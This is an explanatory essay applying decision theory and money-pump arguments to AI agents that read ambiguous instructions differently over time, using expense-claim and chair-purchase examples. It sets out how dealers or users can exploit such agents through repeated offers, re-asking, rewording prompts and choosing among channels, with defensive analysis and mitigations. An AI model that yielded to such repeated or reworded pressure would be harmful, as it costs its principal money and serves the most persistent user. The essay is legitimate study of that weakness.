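# Can an AI be exploited for reading the same ambiguous instruction differently over time?

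## What is switching between acceptable readings?

People give AI agents instructions in ordinary language, which often allows more than one reading, or interpretation. An agent that applies one instruction to hundreds of cases may settle an ambiguity one way in March and the other way in May. Each decision may be defensible. Decision theory, the study of rational choice, can help answer whether the decisions can still add up to a loss and whether someone else can profit from them.

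Suppose a company lets an AI assistant settle its staff's expense claims. The company pays for meals but not overtime when employees are traveling, and for overtime but not meals when they are working away from the office. An engineer traveling between clients has a day-long layover, during which she answers some email, eats twice and waits for her flight. This looks like travel because she is between flights, but it also looks like work because she is in another city on company business during her normal working hours. The people who wrote the policy never considered day-long layovers, and their wording fits either reading.

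A reading is acceptable if the instruction's author could reasonably have meant it. Reading the layover as "travel" or as "work" is acceptable, but reading it as a holiday to be deducted from the engineer's annual leave is not. The company is the principal, the person or organization on whose behalf the AI acts. The engineer is only a user, who submits claims to the assistant but is not the one it works for.

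Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour (2026) draw much the same boundary in *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs*. They study terms with several legitimate interpretations and exclude words with several senses when only one is clearly correct. They also distinguish ambiguity, where a term has several distinct meanings ("harmful" can refer to physical, emotional or reputational harm), from vagueness, where a single meaning has unclear limits (no exact height makes a person tall). The layover involves both. "Work" might mean doing one's job or merely being at the employer's disposal, and even on the narrower meaning, it is unclear how much email makes a day of waiting a working day.

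People already put such questions to AI systems. Gur-Arieh and colleagues mention an Iowa school district that used ChatGPT in 2023 to screen its library catalogue under a law against books depicting "sex acts". They worry that a model picks one meaning where people would have argued about it. With switching, the model may also pick a different meaning next time.

Switching means resolving the same ambiguity with different acceptable readings on different occasions, when no relevant facts have changed. It differs from error, though the two are easy to confuse. If an assistant docks the engineer a day's leave, anyone with the policy can show from that decision alone that it made a mistake. Switching can be detected only by comparing decisions, such as those on the March and May claims, because each is acceptable on its own.

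An assistant that changes its mind after learning something is not switching either. If the finance department writes in April that layovers count as working days, the assistant's decision in May follows from that letter.

Switching is harder to distinguish from fair treatment of cases that differ. Suppose one engineer slept through her layover in a hotel and another spent his finishing a client's report. A careful human clerk might well give her meals and him overtime. But no two layovers are alike in every detail, so an assistant, or an employee arguing with it, can always find some difference to justify a different decision. The definition of switching is therefore useful only if the list of relevant facts stays the same from one claim to the next, so that hours of client work, for example, count in March if they count in May.

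### Readings as scales of value

To reason exactly about switching, one can turn each reading into a scale of value that scores every possible outcome by how well it would serve the instruction on that reading. The scores below are invented for the layover example. A fee to the company lowers the score by one point on every reading of the policy.

| Outcome | Score if the layover is travel | Score if the layover is work |
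|---|---|---|
| A: pay for the meals | 10 | 0 |
| A-: pay for the meals and lose a small fee | 9 | -1 |
| B: pay overtime | 0 | 10 |
| C: pay half the meals and half the overtime | 4 | 4 |

In 1974, the philosopher Isaac Levi proposed a rule called E-admissibility for choosing with several scales at once. Levi (2006), in *Obligation and Permission When There Is a Second Best*, calls an option E-admissible if it maximizes expected utility on at least one of the scales that the agent regards as permissible. Expected utility is a score averaged over the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. When the outcome is certain, as with an expense claim, it is just the score. A rational agent has to choose an E-admissible option, and any of them will do as far as expected utility goes. Levi had defended the underlying idea at length in *Hard Choices* (1986), arguing that an agent with unresolved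 conflicts of value can act rationally without acting optimally. Stewart, in *Conditional Choice with a Vacuous Second Tier*, describes admissible options as the ones that the agent's commitments don't rule out.

With all four outcomes available, A and B are admissible. A- is not, because A beats it in both columns. The compromise C is also inadmissible, although it is not the worst outcome in either column. Levi's own example has the same structure. Two leaders, George and Tony, must agree on what to do about the Iraq War. George ranks staying the course first and leaving at once last, Tony ranks them the other way round, and both put a phased withdrawal in the middle. If their two rankings are the only permissible ones, the rule forbids the phased withdrawal because neither ranks it first.

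Levi then complicates this by arguing that weighted averages of permissible probability judgments, and likewise of permissible utilities, should be permissible too. Averaging the two columns still doesn't make C admissible at 4 points, because under any weighting either A or B gets at least 5. A compromise worth 6 in both columns would score highest under equal weights, so it would be admissible. But averages seem out of place for readings of an instruction. Whoever wrote an expense policy could have meant that layovers are travel, or that they are work, but hardly that they are half of each. It seems better to count only the readings that someone could have meant.

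Levi notes that others, including the economist Amartya Sen, favor a less strict rule, which excludes an option only if some single alternative beats it on every scale. That rule would allow C. Both rules exclude A- whenever A is available, which is what matters for whether the AI can be exploited.

An option's admissibility also depends on what else is on offer. If A is removed, A- becomes the best remaining outcome on the travel scale, so the rule that excluded it now allows it. Levi openly accepts this dependence. When the only options are staying the course and a phased withdrawal, he permits both. Stewart concludes more generally that E-admissibility does not reduce to a single ranking from best to worst, or even to pairwise comparisons. This matters for an assistant that meets its options one pair at a time, because an outcome it should never have picked from the full list can seem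 acceptable later.

An assistant could put a probability on each reading. If it thought it 60 percent likely that the company meant "travel", A would score 6 on average, A- would score 5 and B would score 4. That is an ordinary ranking, and an assistant that followed it would pay for the meals every time. This approach is reasonable (as is asking) when the author had one meaning in mind and the assistant doesn't know which. But the authors never considered the layover, and there may be no fact about what they meant. Levi makes a parallel point about values. In his view value judgments are neither true nor false, so an agent torn between two of them cannot be unsure which is true, and has nothing to attach the probabilities to. The set of scales fits ambiguity like that of the layover, where the instruction leaves the matter open.

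### Gaps, ties and small fees

An assistant that prefers neither A nor B may be indifferent between them or have a preferential gap. If it is indifferent, it values them equally, so any small improvement to one would make it prefer that one. With a preferential gap, it would still prefer neither after one became slightly better or worse.

Philosophers tell indifference from a gap by the small-improvement test. Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, illustrates indifference with two pots that each hold ten dollar bills. If a bill is added to one pot, the agent takes that pot, and if a bill is removed from it instead, the agent takes the other. With a gap, such a small change need not settle the choice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* gives Joseph Raz's example of someone choosing between a successful career as a lawyer and one as a clarinetist,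 neither of which seems better. If the two were equally good, a slightly better legal career would be better than the musical one, but it doesn't seem to be. Bales, Cohen and Handfield, in *Decision theory for agents with incomplete preferences*, imagine being torn between a picnic and bowling when the tram fare to the picnic goes up by ten cents. The picnic was better at the old fare, but the increase doesn't make bowling the better choice.

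In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson (2022) defines a souring as a version of an option that is certainly worse in one respect the agent cares about and otherwise the same. The more expensive picnic is a souring of the cheaper one, and A- in the table is a souring of A. A- still beats B by 9 to 0 if the layover is travel and still loses by 10 to -1 if it is work, so the fee doesn't settle which option is better. The gap remains after this souring, but a large enough fee would close it. With a fee of 11 points, A- would score -1 and -11, and B would win on both scales.

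*Small amendment arguments* (Van Hees, Jitendranath and Luttens, 2024) shows that if we worsen an option instead of improving it, the test must assume that anyone who is indifferent between B and A, and prefers A to A-, also prefers B to A-. People who violate this assumption could appear to have a gap in their preferences when they are only inconsistent. With scales of value, the assumption holds automatically if "indifferent" means equal scores on every scale and "prefers" means a score at least as high on every scale and higher on at least one, because B then has the same scores as A and must be preferred to anything A is preferred to.

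Gustafsson treats a gap as several rankings held at once, an account that comes from the philosopher Wlodek Rabinowicz. The table fits this account exactly. One ranking puts B first, then A, then A-, and the other puts A first, then A-, then B. Rabinowicz had in mind an agent undecided between two rankings of its own. Here the assistant may have no preference of its own, and the rankings come from two possible meanings of its instruction.

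Watching an assistant switch between outcomes does not show whether it is indifferent between them or has a gap, because, as Thornley points out, an agent that has to choose may choose arbitrarily in either case. To tell the difference, one would have to attach a small fee to one of the outcomes. An indifferent assistant would stop choosing that outcome at once, while an assistant with a gap might keep switching and sometimes pay the fee. Gustafsson observes that without this difference the distinction would have no practical use, since relabeling all the ties of an agent with orthodox preferences as gaps does not make it easier to exploit.

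### Who loses?

Switching creates two dangers. One is the money pump, a series of offers that each seem acceptable when made but together leave the agent worse off than if it had refused them all. Gustafsson describes the victim as paying for something it could have kept for free. The assistant would do this if it moved a claim from meals to overtime and then paid a correction fee to move it back. The company would end up with A- when it could have had A. Since A- scores lower in both columns, the company is worse off whatever its policy meant by "travel". The loss falls on the principal whose money the assistant spends, or on the agent itself if it acts on its own account.

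An assistant that switches between acceptable readings could run down its principal's money without an adversary being involved or anyone gaining. Thornley reserves the word "exploited" for cases where the agent's loss is someone else's gain, and a correction fee might only cover a clerk's lost time.

Cherry-picking is a user's practice of obtaining, case by case, whichever acceptable reading favors that user. For example, an engineer asks for a layover to count as travel when she has a receipt for an expensive dinner, and as work when she has had a long day and a cheap sandwich. Over a year she collects more than she would have if the assistant had kept to either reading. The company pays the difference, or her colleagues do if the budget is fixed and they never thought to ask. Yet none of these decisions need involve a wasted fee, and each was the best one available on some acceptable reading.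 The company can't prove its loss from the scores of a single claim, as it can with A-. It has to compare the year's claims with what one steady reading would have produced, and explain why it was entitled to a steady reading.

Cherry-picking is also weaker evidence than a money pump that the assistant is irrational. Gustafsson counts a money pump against an agent's rationality only if the agent knows the whole series of offers in advance, because an agent can lose to someone who knows more without being irrational. Cherry-picking seldom meets that condition. The engineer knows what she spent, how long she worked and which claim she plans to file next, and the assistant may know none of it until she asks. It can reason correctly about every claim and still give her the reading that is better for her each time.

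## How can acceptable choices add up to a sure loss?

Suppose a company tells an AI purchasing assistant to get "good value" on office chairs. This could mean chairs that last for years or chairs that are cheap, and the company would accept either reading. The assistant has a set of sturdy chairs (A) on order, and the dealer also stocks a cheap set (B). The scores below are invented and already account for the chairs' prices. A fee of one unit lowers the score by one point on both readings.

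| What the company ends up with | Score if "good value" means durable | Score if "good value" means cheap |
|---|---|---|
| A: the sturdy chairs | 10 | 4 |
| B: the cheap chairs | 4 | 10 |
| A-: the sturdy chairs, minus a one-unit fee | 9 | 3 |

The dealer offers to change the order from A to B for free. On the price reading the score rises from 4 to 10, so the assistant accepts. The dealer then offers to change the order back for one unit. On the durability reading the score rises from 4 to 9, so the assistant accepts again. The company now has the chairs it started with and is one unit poorer, which is outcome A-. Each swap was acceptable when the assistant made it, but A- scores lower than A in both columns, so the company is worse off whichever reading of "good value" it intended.

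The philosopher Ruth Chang's *Introduction* to a 1997 collection on values that cannot easily be compared describes the same pattern with drinks. A person trades a steaming cup of tea for a coffee that she cannot compare with it in taste. She then trades the coffee for a cup of tea that is less hot and less fresh than her first. Some philosophers hold that a choice between incomparable things can be justified. If they are right, both trades may be justified, even though they leave her with a tea she considers worse than the one she had. Chang challenges these philosophers to explain, without an ad hoc rule, why making both trades is irrational.

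Gustafsson calls this the Single-Souring Money Pump because it requires a soured version of only one option. An agent that goes through with it violates his Principle of Unexploitability, under which it is irrational to knowingly pay for something one could have kept for free. The payment can be something other than money, such as a later delivery date if the company cares about delivery dates.

### Repeating the swap

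The dealer can now offer B again. Once the company has paid n fees, the sturdy chairs (A) score 10 - n for durability and 4 - n for price, while the cheap chairs (B) score 4 - n for durability and 10 - n for price. The fees lower every score equally because the money is gone whichever set the company takes. B is therefore still six points ahead on price, and when the dealer offers A back for another fee, A is still five points ahead on durability. The assistant has no more reason to refuse in the hundredth round than in the first.

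After seven rounds, the company has sturdy chairs that score 3 and -3. That is worse on both readings than the cheap chairs, which it could have had for free at the first swap. The assistant would have refused on either reading to pay seven units at once, and it pays them in separate fees only because each fee is smaller than the difference between the two chairs' scores.

Chang calls the victims "merit pumps" and imagines the pattern repeating across many kinds of choice until it leaves people with lives barely worth living. Gustafsson also describes ruinous money pumps, but assumes that the agent's preferences stay the same as it loses small amounts of money. A real company's preferences might change. With its furniture budget nearly spent, it might care so much about price that sturdy chairs were no longer good value on any acceptable reading. A careful assistant would treat the smaller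 budget as a relevant new fact, but by then most of the money would be gone.

### Which swap was the mistake?

Gustafsson analyzes the pump as a two-step decision, with both steps known to the agent from the start. At the first step, the agent can keep A or move on to the second, where it has to choose between B and A-. Those two have a preferential gap between them, and Levi's rule allows either once A is no longer available, so neither choice at the second step is irrational.

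But if neither swap is irrational, it is hard to see how the two together could be. Gustafsson argues that an irrational series of choices must contain at least one irrational choice if the agent's beliefs and preferences are themselves rational. An agent can act only at particular moments, so a rule against the whole series doesn't help it if each individual choice is allowed.

Gustafsson blames the first swap. When the dealer offers the sturdy chairs back for a fee, the chance to keep them for free has passed, and that sunk cost shouldn't affect the decision. Looking back, the assistant has reason to regret giving up A, but not turning down B, since B is no better than what it has now. He adds that whether a choice is rational can't depend on what the agent does afterward, so the free swap is irrational even if the assistant then keeps B. An assistant that knew both offers were coming should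 therefore refuse the first. B is not better than A on both readings, and A- is worse on both, so the swap risks a loss and can't lead to a clear gain.

This seems too strict for an assistant with a dependable habit. Suppose the company has tested the assistant and found that it never pays to change an order back. Then the free swap leads to B, which is good value on the price reading, and nobody loses anything. Gustafsson considers a similar case, in which the agent is certain how it will break the tie later. He replies that this certainty doesn't weaken his argument, because the argument assumes nothing about what the agent believes it will do. But a company that only wanted to avoid losing money would still have no reason to forbid the swap.

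According to Gustafsson, Rabinowicz (2012), in *Value relations revisited*, denies that one of the choices must be at fault. Rabinowicz describes an agent undecided between two rankings of A, B and A-. The first trade is acceptable on one ranking and the second on the other, but neither ranking makes the two trades together acceptable, since both put A above A-. Gustafsson objects that this agent fails to look ahead. In reply, Rabinowicz suggested an agent that confidently but wrongly expects to stay with B. Gustafsson answers that this agent still has no guidance about when to stop trading.

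Rabinowicz's description may be more useful to someone auditing an AI. An auditor who checks the chair orders one at a time will find an acceptable reading behind each, but one who looks for a single reading that supports both swaps won't find any.

### Can the dealer count on it?

Gustafsson calls a money pump forcing if rationality requires the agent to go along at every step. He illustrates the basic idea of a money pump with a story set in 1955. A dean has offered a candidate a full professorship at $5,000. The candidate prefers an assistant professorship at $6,000 because it pays a lot more. He prefers an associate professorship at $5,500 to the assistant one because it has more prestige for only slightly less money, and he prefers the full professorship to the associate one for the same reason. He slips the dean $20 for each change of contract and ends up with his first offer, $60 poorer.

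A candidate who saw this coming would stop after the first change. But the dean can exploit even a candidate with foresight by changing the order of the offers. He first asks for $20 to let the candidate keep the full professorship. If the candidate refuses, the dean will offer to exchange it for the associate professorship, and if the candidate refuses that too, for the assistant professorship. The candidate reasons backward from the last offer, which he would accept. Turning down the associate professorship would therefore leave him with the assistant one, which he likes less, so he would take the associate professorship. He prefers the full professorship to that, even after paying $20, so he pays at once to keep a contract he already has.

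The purchasing assistant's preferences don't form a cycle like this. Its money pump is non-forcing, meaning that no step is irrational but the agent could rationally decline at least one. Philosophers disagree about how to describe that freedom. Martin Peterson's *Parity, Clumpiness and Rational Choice* (2007) assumes that an agent may choose either of two options that are "on a par", meaning that they are comparable but neither is better and they are not equal. It concludes that such an agent can be money-pumped. Gustafsson thinks that when there is a gap, neither choice is irrational, but neither is positively permitted. He also objects that Peterson's agent doesn't look ahead. On either description, the assistant can stop at B.

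Gustafsson concedes that this makes a non-forcing pump a poor way to exploit anyone. The dealer has traded the cheap chairs for the sturdy ones and is hoping for a fee. If the assistant keeps the cheap chairs, they have only swapped chairs, which may neither benefit the dealer nor harm the company.

The concession is convincing if the dealer makes two offers and leaves, but much less so if the dealer can come back. Suppose the assistant keeps no record of earlier offers and is equally likely to use either reading each time. If it refuses to buy back the sturdy chairs this week, the dealer can ask again next week, and the chance that it refuses ten times in a row is 1 in 1,024. Moving the assistant from A to B takes two offers on average, and moving it back takes two more, so the dealer collects an average of one unit for every four offers.

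Making the assistant more consistent slows the loss but doesn't end it. If the assistant uses the durability reading nine times out of ten, the dealer needs ten offers on average to get it to give up the sturdy chairs, but only slightly more than one to sell them back. The assistant therefore still loses a unit about every eleven offers. The loss stops only if the assistant always refuses one of the two swaps.

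If contacting the assistant costs the dealer more than a quarter of a unit each time, the one-unit fee isn't worth collecting, even from the assistant that switches half the time. But an automated message costs very little, and the dealer can raise the fee, since the sturdy chairs are still the better choice on durability at any fee below six units. A dealer who sells both sets as ordinary stock may not mind which one they are left with.

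Persistence also matters in the literature on circular preferences. In *Money Pump with Foresight*, Rabinowicz (2000) presents a pump that foresight cannot stop and attributes its success to the would-be exploiter's persistence. Gustafsson describes a pump in which the exploiter repeats rejected offers, up to a total of three offers. Reasoning backward, the victim accepts all three. Gustafsson points out that this version is open to doubt because it assumes the victim would go on trusting its own rationality even after making irrational choices. A victim with circular preferences wants every trade, so it will accept an offer that is repeated. A purchasing assistant with a gap could refuse forever, so persistence makes its loss likely but not compulsory.

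Competition among exploiters might not help the victims much. Gustafsson discusses a suggestion that it would bring the price down, and replies that each exploiter would make less profit but the victims would still lose their money.

Few buyers know in advance how often a dealer will call, so an assistant that loses money this way might not even count as irrational by Gustafsson's standard. He is testing whether a set of preferences is rational, so a money pump only has to be possible, however unlikely it is. But the company needs to know how often such offers will come and how much they will cost.

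### When both first choices can lead to a loss

An assistant that follows Gustafsson's advice can avoid the single-souring pump by keeping A. Now suppose the dealer allows free changes today but will charge one unit for any change tomorrow. The assistant has A on order and will decide once each day.

| Today | Tomorrow | Result | Durability | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep A | Keep A | A | 10 | 4 |
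| Keep A | Pay to change to B | B- | 3 | 9 |
| Change to B for free | Keep B | B | 4 | 10 |
| Change to B for free | Pay to change back to A | A- | 9 | 3 |

If the assistant keeps A today because the chairs are durable, it may decide tomorrow that price matters and pay to switch to the cheap chairs, B, which it could have had for free today. If it switches to B today, it may pay tomorrow to get A back, so either first choice can lead to a loss. Gustafsson calls this the Dual-Souring Money Pump, since both options now have a soured version, and credits it to Peter Hammond (1988). Caution at the first step doesn't protect the assistant, but Gustafsson needs a longer series of offers, the Precaution Money Pump, to argue that a cautious agent would be forced to pay.

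He doesn't think the dual-sourcing pump is a plausible way to exploit anyone either, because the dealer may again end up swapping one set of chairs for the other. The two bad results also differ. A- is worse on both readings than the A the company started with. B- is worse than B, which the assistant could have had for free, but it isn't worse than A on the price reading. A company that ends up with B- has therefore missed a bargain, but it hasn't lost anything it clearly preferred to keep.

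Gustafsson distinguishes paying for what one could have kept, which may be proof of irrationality, from missing a sure gain, which isn't. Even an agent with faultless preferences may have to miss a sure gain. He imagines an endless series of offers, each adding a little money. The agent can stop at any point and keep what it has, but if it accepts every offer, it has to give everything back and pay a penalty. Wherever it stops, it could have had more by stopping later.

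The distinction matters somewhat less in repeated dealings. An assistant that pays to change to B has chairs that score 3 and 9. If it then pays to change back, it has sturdy chairs that score 8 and 2, which is an improvement on the durability reading. Each switch to B and back costs two units. This can happen even if the dealer isn't trying to exploit the assistant, since an ordinary charge for changing an order has the same effect.

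*Seeming Incomparability and Rational Choice* uses the same two-step structure to question whether the agent has done anything irrational at all. *Seeming Incomparability and Rational Choice* sets out three principles that each look sound:

- It is less rational to carry out a series of choices that one knows will end in a worse result than another available series than to carry out one that will not.
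- One series can be more rational than another only if the individual choices in it differ in rationality.
- When only the value of the options matters, the rationality of a choice depends only on how the options still available compare.

The chairs show how these principles conflict. Suppose the assistant has to choose between B and A-. If it got there by giving up A, taking A- would complete a losing series, so the first two principles imply that B is the more rational choice. Now suppose it had instead started by choosing A- over an improved version of the cheap chairs, which scored 5 and 11, and the dealer then offered the ordinary B in exchange. This time, taking B would complete a losing series, so A- is the more rational choice. But the two options are the same in both cases, and by the third principle, how the assistant reached them can't change how they compare.

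The paper gives up the first principle and concludes that an agent can money-pump itself without being any less rational. It supports this with the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players each do what is best for themselves whatever the other does, and both end up worse off than if they had cooperated. If the agent's earlier and later selves are like two players, a bad joint result doesn't show that either of them reasoned badly. The comparison seems more natural for an AI that handles each order in a new session, with no memory of the last one, than for a person who remembers their earlier choices. But the company still loses money, because it pays the fees for both selves' choices.

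### What has to be true for the loss to occur

An assistant that was indifferent between the chairs would be safe, because it would refuse to pay the first fee to swap them. The loss requires the assistant to prefer one kind of chair by more than the fee, and then to switch its preference when it reads the instruction differently. An assistant that always took the instruction to mean durability would never give up the sturdy chairs.

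To recognize the loss, the assistant also has to keep each reading's scores together. Suppose it recorded only a range for each option, from 4 to 10 for both A and B and from 3 to 9 for A-. Rabinowicz (2008) examines a rule, proposed by the philosopher Joshua Gert, that one option is better than another only if its lowest value is above the other's highest. By that rule, A is not better than A-, although they differ only by a wasted fee. Rabinowicz gives the example of trips to Australia and South Africa. A $100 bonus makes either trip better than the same trip without it, but need not make it better than the other trip. No set of ranges can represent all of these comparisons under Gert's rule.

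There must also be more than one decision. An assistant that places a final order and can't change it is safe from both pumps, which require it to return to the same goods. But switching readings can also be wasteful across separate purchases. Suppose sturdy chairs score 10 for durability and 4 for price, while cheap chairs score 4 and 5. Sturdy desks score 5 and 4, and cheap desks score 4 and 10. An assistant could buy the cheap chairs on the price reading and the sturdy desks on the durability reading. If the scores add up across purchases, the total is 9 on each reading. Sturdy chairs and cheap desks would have scored 14 on each. The company has again done worse than it could have on both readings, even though nobody charged a fee or made a second offer. This is a sure loss compared with another set of acceptable purchases, though it isn't a money pump, since the company hasn't paid for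 anything it could have kept.

Finally, the assistant has to judge its choices one at a time, by ignoring the future or by ignoring the past. If it ignores the future, it treats each offer as if it were the last, which Gustafsson calls myopic choice. An assistant that looked ahead could escape the single-souring pump by refusing the free swap. If it ignores the past, it considers only the options it can still reach. Gustafsson calls the principle behind this Decision-Tree Separability, and the dual-souring pump can exploit an agent that follows it, no matter how far ahead the agent looks. Thornley stresses that the conclusions of money-pump arguments are not theorems, because they rest on substantive assumptions that may be false. An assistant that remembered turning down A, and refused anything worse than A from then on, would drop Decision-Tree Separability and keep the cheap chairs.

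## How can users profit by picking among readings?

An employee who cherry-picks can profit just by seeing which reading pays her more and getting the assistant to use it. Unlike the chair dealer, she doesn't need the assistant to return to an option it had given up, or to pay for doing so.

Suppose the engineer's meals during her layover cost $100 and her waiting hours are worth $100 in overtime.

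| How the assistant treats the layover | Meals | Overtime | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| As travel, for both claims | $100 | $0 | $100 |
| As work, for both claims | $0 | $100 | $100 |
| As travel for the meal claim, as work for the overtime claim | $100 | $100 | $200 |

An employee submits meal receipts from a trip on Monday, and the assistant pays them because she was traveling. On Friday she submits overtime hours for the same trip, and the assistant pays those because she was working. Some acceptable reading of the instruction allows each payment, but none allows both, since the company pays for either meals or overtime.

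A user can profit even if the assistant's preferences are not at fault. An assistant that is indifferent between paying for meals and paying overtime is safe from the money pumps, but it may still break the tie one way on Monday and the other way on Friday. The engineer would also collect $200 if the company ran two assistants, one for expenses that always reads layovers as travel and one for payroll that always reads them as work.

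An auditor could catch this by noticing two claims for the same day, but it is harder to catch if she spreads her choices over several trips. Say one layover involves $140 of meals and $60 of overtime, and the next involves $60 of meals and $140 of overtime. Either reading pays her $200 in total if it is applied to both trips. If she claims meals for the first and overtime for the second, she gets $280 without the company paying twice for anything.

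### Asking again

If the assistant refuses a claim, the engineer can submit the same claim in a new conversation. Suppose each request independently has a chance p of producing the reading she wants. All n requests fail with chance (1 - p)^n, so at least one succeeds with chance 1 - (1 - p)^n. With p = 0.2 and n = 10, she succeeds about 89 percent of the time.

| Chance per request | 1 request | 10 requests | 50 requests |
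|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 10% | 39% |
| 5% | 5% | 40% | 92% |
| 20% | 20% | 89% | over 99.9% |

If each request has a probability p of getting the favorable reading, a user who keeps asking needs 1/p requests on average, which is five when p = 0.2. Even a rate of one in a hundred offers little protection, because a script that sends 300 requests would get the favorable reading at least once 95 percent of the time.

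The formula fails if the requests aren't independent. For example, p may average 0.2 because the assistant always grants one type of claim in five and never grants the rest. Making the same request ten times then works no better than making it once. *Security and Privacy Prompts in the Wild* (2026) tested five models on 270 questions about computer security and privacy, asking each question ten times. Depending on the model, 90 to 97 percent of the questions got consistent answers. Repeating an identical request may therefore often gain nothing, although these were users' everyday questions, not ambiguous rules.

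### Rewording

A user who keeps getting the same refusal can change the question. The engineer might ask "Was I traveling?" when she has receipts and "Was I on duty?" when she has hours, without misstating any fact. (If she invents a client call, the assistant's decision follows from a lie, which is a different problem.)

*Prompting from the bench* (Purushothama, Min and colleagues, 2026) tested whether rewording a question changes a model's conclusion, using 138 hypothetical insurance disputes. In a similar dispute, based on a real case, a contractor has insurance for "landscaping", and a child gets hurt on an in-ground trampoline that he installed. The researchers asked each question in nine ways, for instance by changing "yes or no" to "no or yes", or by asking whether the model agreed that the insurance covered the loss. Such changes could reverse the conclusion, and the researchers warn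 that parties with an interest in the outcome could exploit this. The models tested included GPT-4, which dates from 2023, so newer ones may be more consistent.

If each wording always gets the same answer, the re-asking formula still applies, with p as the share of wordings that produce the favorable reading and n as the number of wordings the user tries at random. A user who learns from each refusal will do better than the formula predicts.

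### Choosing who answers

A company may offer the same assistant by chat, email and phone, or keep an older version running alongside the new one. If these channels or versions read the policy differently, the engineer can submit each claim to the one whose reading favors it.

In court, this is called forum shopping, which means filing a case where the judge seems likely to favor it. In some US federal courts, plaintiffs could choose their judge by filing in a division where only that judge sat. Alan Albright was the only district judge in Waco, Texas, and he handled 23 percent of all patent cases filed in the United States in 2021, according to the law firm Goodwin's *Chief Judge of Western District of Texas Changes Waco Patent Case Assignment* (2022). Goodwin attributes this to his procedures, which set early deadlines, and to his openly stated wish to hear patent cases. Plaintiffs may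 therefore have chosen him for his schedule as much as for how he read patent law.

In July 2022 the district's chief judge ordered that new Waco patent cases be assigned at random. The ABA Journal's *Federal judge sitting atop mound of patent litigation loses perch* put the number of judges sharing them at a dozen, so an even split would have given Albright about 8 percent. Goodwin (2023) reported that he still received nearly half over the next seven months. That was far below the 97 percent he had received in August 2021, but a user who knew the new odds would still have filed in Waco.

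In 2024, the federal judiciary's policy-making body went further, amending its policy to call for random selection of judges across a whole district when a lawsuit seeks to block or compel government action (U.S. Courts, *Conference Acts to Promote Random Case Assignment*, 2024). Random assignment stops a litigant from picking the judge, but other litigants can still file the same challenge elsewhere.

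Justice Neil Gorsuch described that second problem in his concurrence in the U.S. Supreme Court case *Department of Homeland Security v. New York* (2020). At the time, a single district judge could suspend a federal rule nationwide. Plaintiffs weren't bound by defeats in cases they hadn't been parties to, so opponents of a rule could keep trying in other courts. The government needed what Gorsuch called a "94-to-0 win" across the country's 94 judicial districts. By the re-asking formula, if the government had a 99 percent chance of winning in each district and the results were independent, it would win in all 94 only 39 percent of the time.

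In 2025 the Supreme Court ended these universal injunctions in *Trump v. CASA*. Opponents of a rule can still sue in many places, but each win is now less valuable because it protects only the plaintiffs in that case, unless they organize a class action. A company could similarly make the assistant's answer to one engineer apply only to that engineer's claim.

### Sharing what worked

That limit wouldn't stop engineers from telling one another how to ask. Suppose one of them tries a hundred wordings, finds one that nearly always gets overtime approved and shares it with her colleagues. They then get the favorable reading on their first request and don't leave a suspicious trail of refusals. If the assistant also follows its own past decisions, users have another reason to arrange which cases it sees first.

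### Why selection doesn't average out

Suppose 1,000 engineers each have one layover. Half of them have $140 of meals and $60 of overtime, and the other half have the reverse. Either reading, applied to everyone, costs the company $100,000. If the assistant picks a reading at random for each engineer, and each accepts the first answer, some get $140 and others get $60 through luck alone, which they may well resent. But the company's bill stays close to $100,000, usually within about $1,300, because the high and low payments roughly cancel out. If every engineer instead keeps asking until she gets the reading that suits her, the bill rises to $140,000, because there are no low payments to offset the high ones.

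Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, studied social science research that uses language models to label texts and then tests hypotheses on the labels. They repeated 37 labeling tasks from 21 published studies with 18 models and several wordings of the instructions. A researcher who picked one reasonable setup at random would have reached a wrong conclusion for about 31 percent of the hypotheses, even with the best models. A researcher who tried the setups and kept the one that gave the result they wanted could have reported an effect for 94.4 percent of the hypotheses that had no true effect. The same researcher could also have made 68.3 percent of the real effects appear to run in the opposite direction.

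The 31 percent covers all wrong conclusions, most of which were failures to detect real effects. The chance of finding a false effect without trying to was therefore probably lower, which would make the contrast with 94.4 percent even greater. Unlike the layover example, these hypotheses have right answers, so the study shows how much selection can achieve but not how often acceptable readings differ.

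The 31 percent also shows that averaging removes only the random part of an assistant's inconsistency. If the assistant reads layovers as work 80 percent of the time, most of a thousand engineers who each ask once will get overtime, and adding more engineers won't balance that out.

### When the gain is small

Asking again is worthwhile only if the chance of success times the gain exceeds the cost of a request. With p = 0.2 and $100 at stake, the engineer should stop if each new request costs her more than $20 in time or fees. A slow form or a small charge for resubmitting may be enough to discourage repeat requests, though it also burdens people who ask again because they forgot a receipt.

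A log of refused requests also helps, because it lets a reviewer distinguish an approval after nine refusals from one on the first try. *Prompt-Hacking* (2025) reports a similar recommendation for research, treating it as a serious oversight to leave out the number and history of unsuccessful prompts. But a log is useful only if it connects requests across channels and accounts, and it won't show that someone borrowed a colleague's wording.

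Users also gain little if the readings barely differ in value. If travel pays $100 and work pays $97, a user who always picks the better reading gains $3 a claim.

Cherry-picking is harmless when nobody else relies on the answer. Someone who tells an assistant to plan "light" dinners, and keeps asking until it counts lasagna as light, is both the user and the principal. A researcher who labels texts with a language model is also its principal, but selecting a convenient result harms the readers who believe it.

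### Holding users to what they said

A company can try to make its assistant more consistent, or it can hold users to positions they have already taken. Courts hold parties to their positions through judicial estoppel, which stops a party that won with one position from adopting a contrary one in a later case.

In *New Hampshire v. Maine* (2001), the U.S. Supreme Court applied judicial estoppel, which can bar a party that won with one position from later taking a contradictory one, to two readings of one phrase. In 1740 King George II had set the boundary between the two territories at the "Middle of the River". During a dispute over lobster fishing in the 1970s, the states agreed that this meant the middle of the main shipping channel. An official appointed by the Court thought it meant the geographic middle, but the Court accepted the states' definition as a reasonable reading of an imprecise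 term. That judgment fixed only the offshore part of the boundary. In 2000 New Hampshire argued that the inland part ran along the Maine shore, which would have given it the whole river and a naval shipyard.

The Court dismissed the case. It considered whether the new position was clearly inconsistent with the old one, whether a court had accepted the old one, and whether the change would give New Hampshire an unfair advantage or unfairly harm Maine. The justices didn't treat these factors as a complete or rigid test. They said a party might be allowed to change its position if the earlier one was an honest mistake, or if the facts or public policy had changed. New Hampshire couldn't claim an honest mistake, because it had access to the same historical documents 25 years earlier.

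An engineer who collects meal money for a layover and then claims overtime for the same layover meets all three conditions. A clear inconsistency between two different layovers is harder to show, since no two are quite alike.

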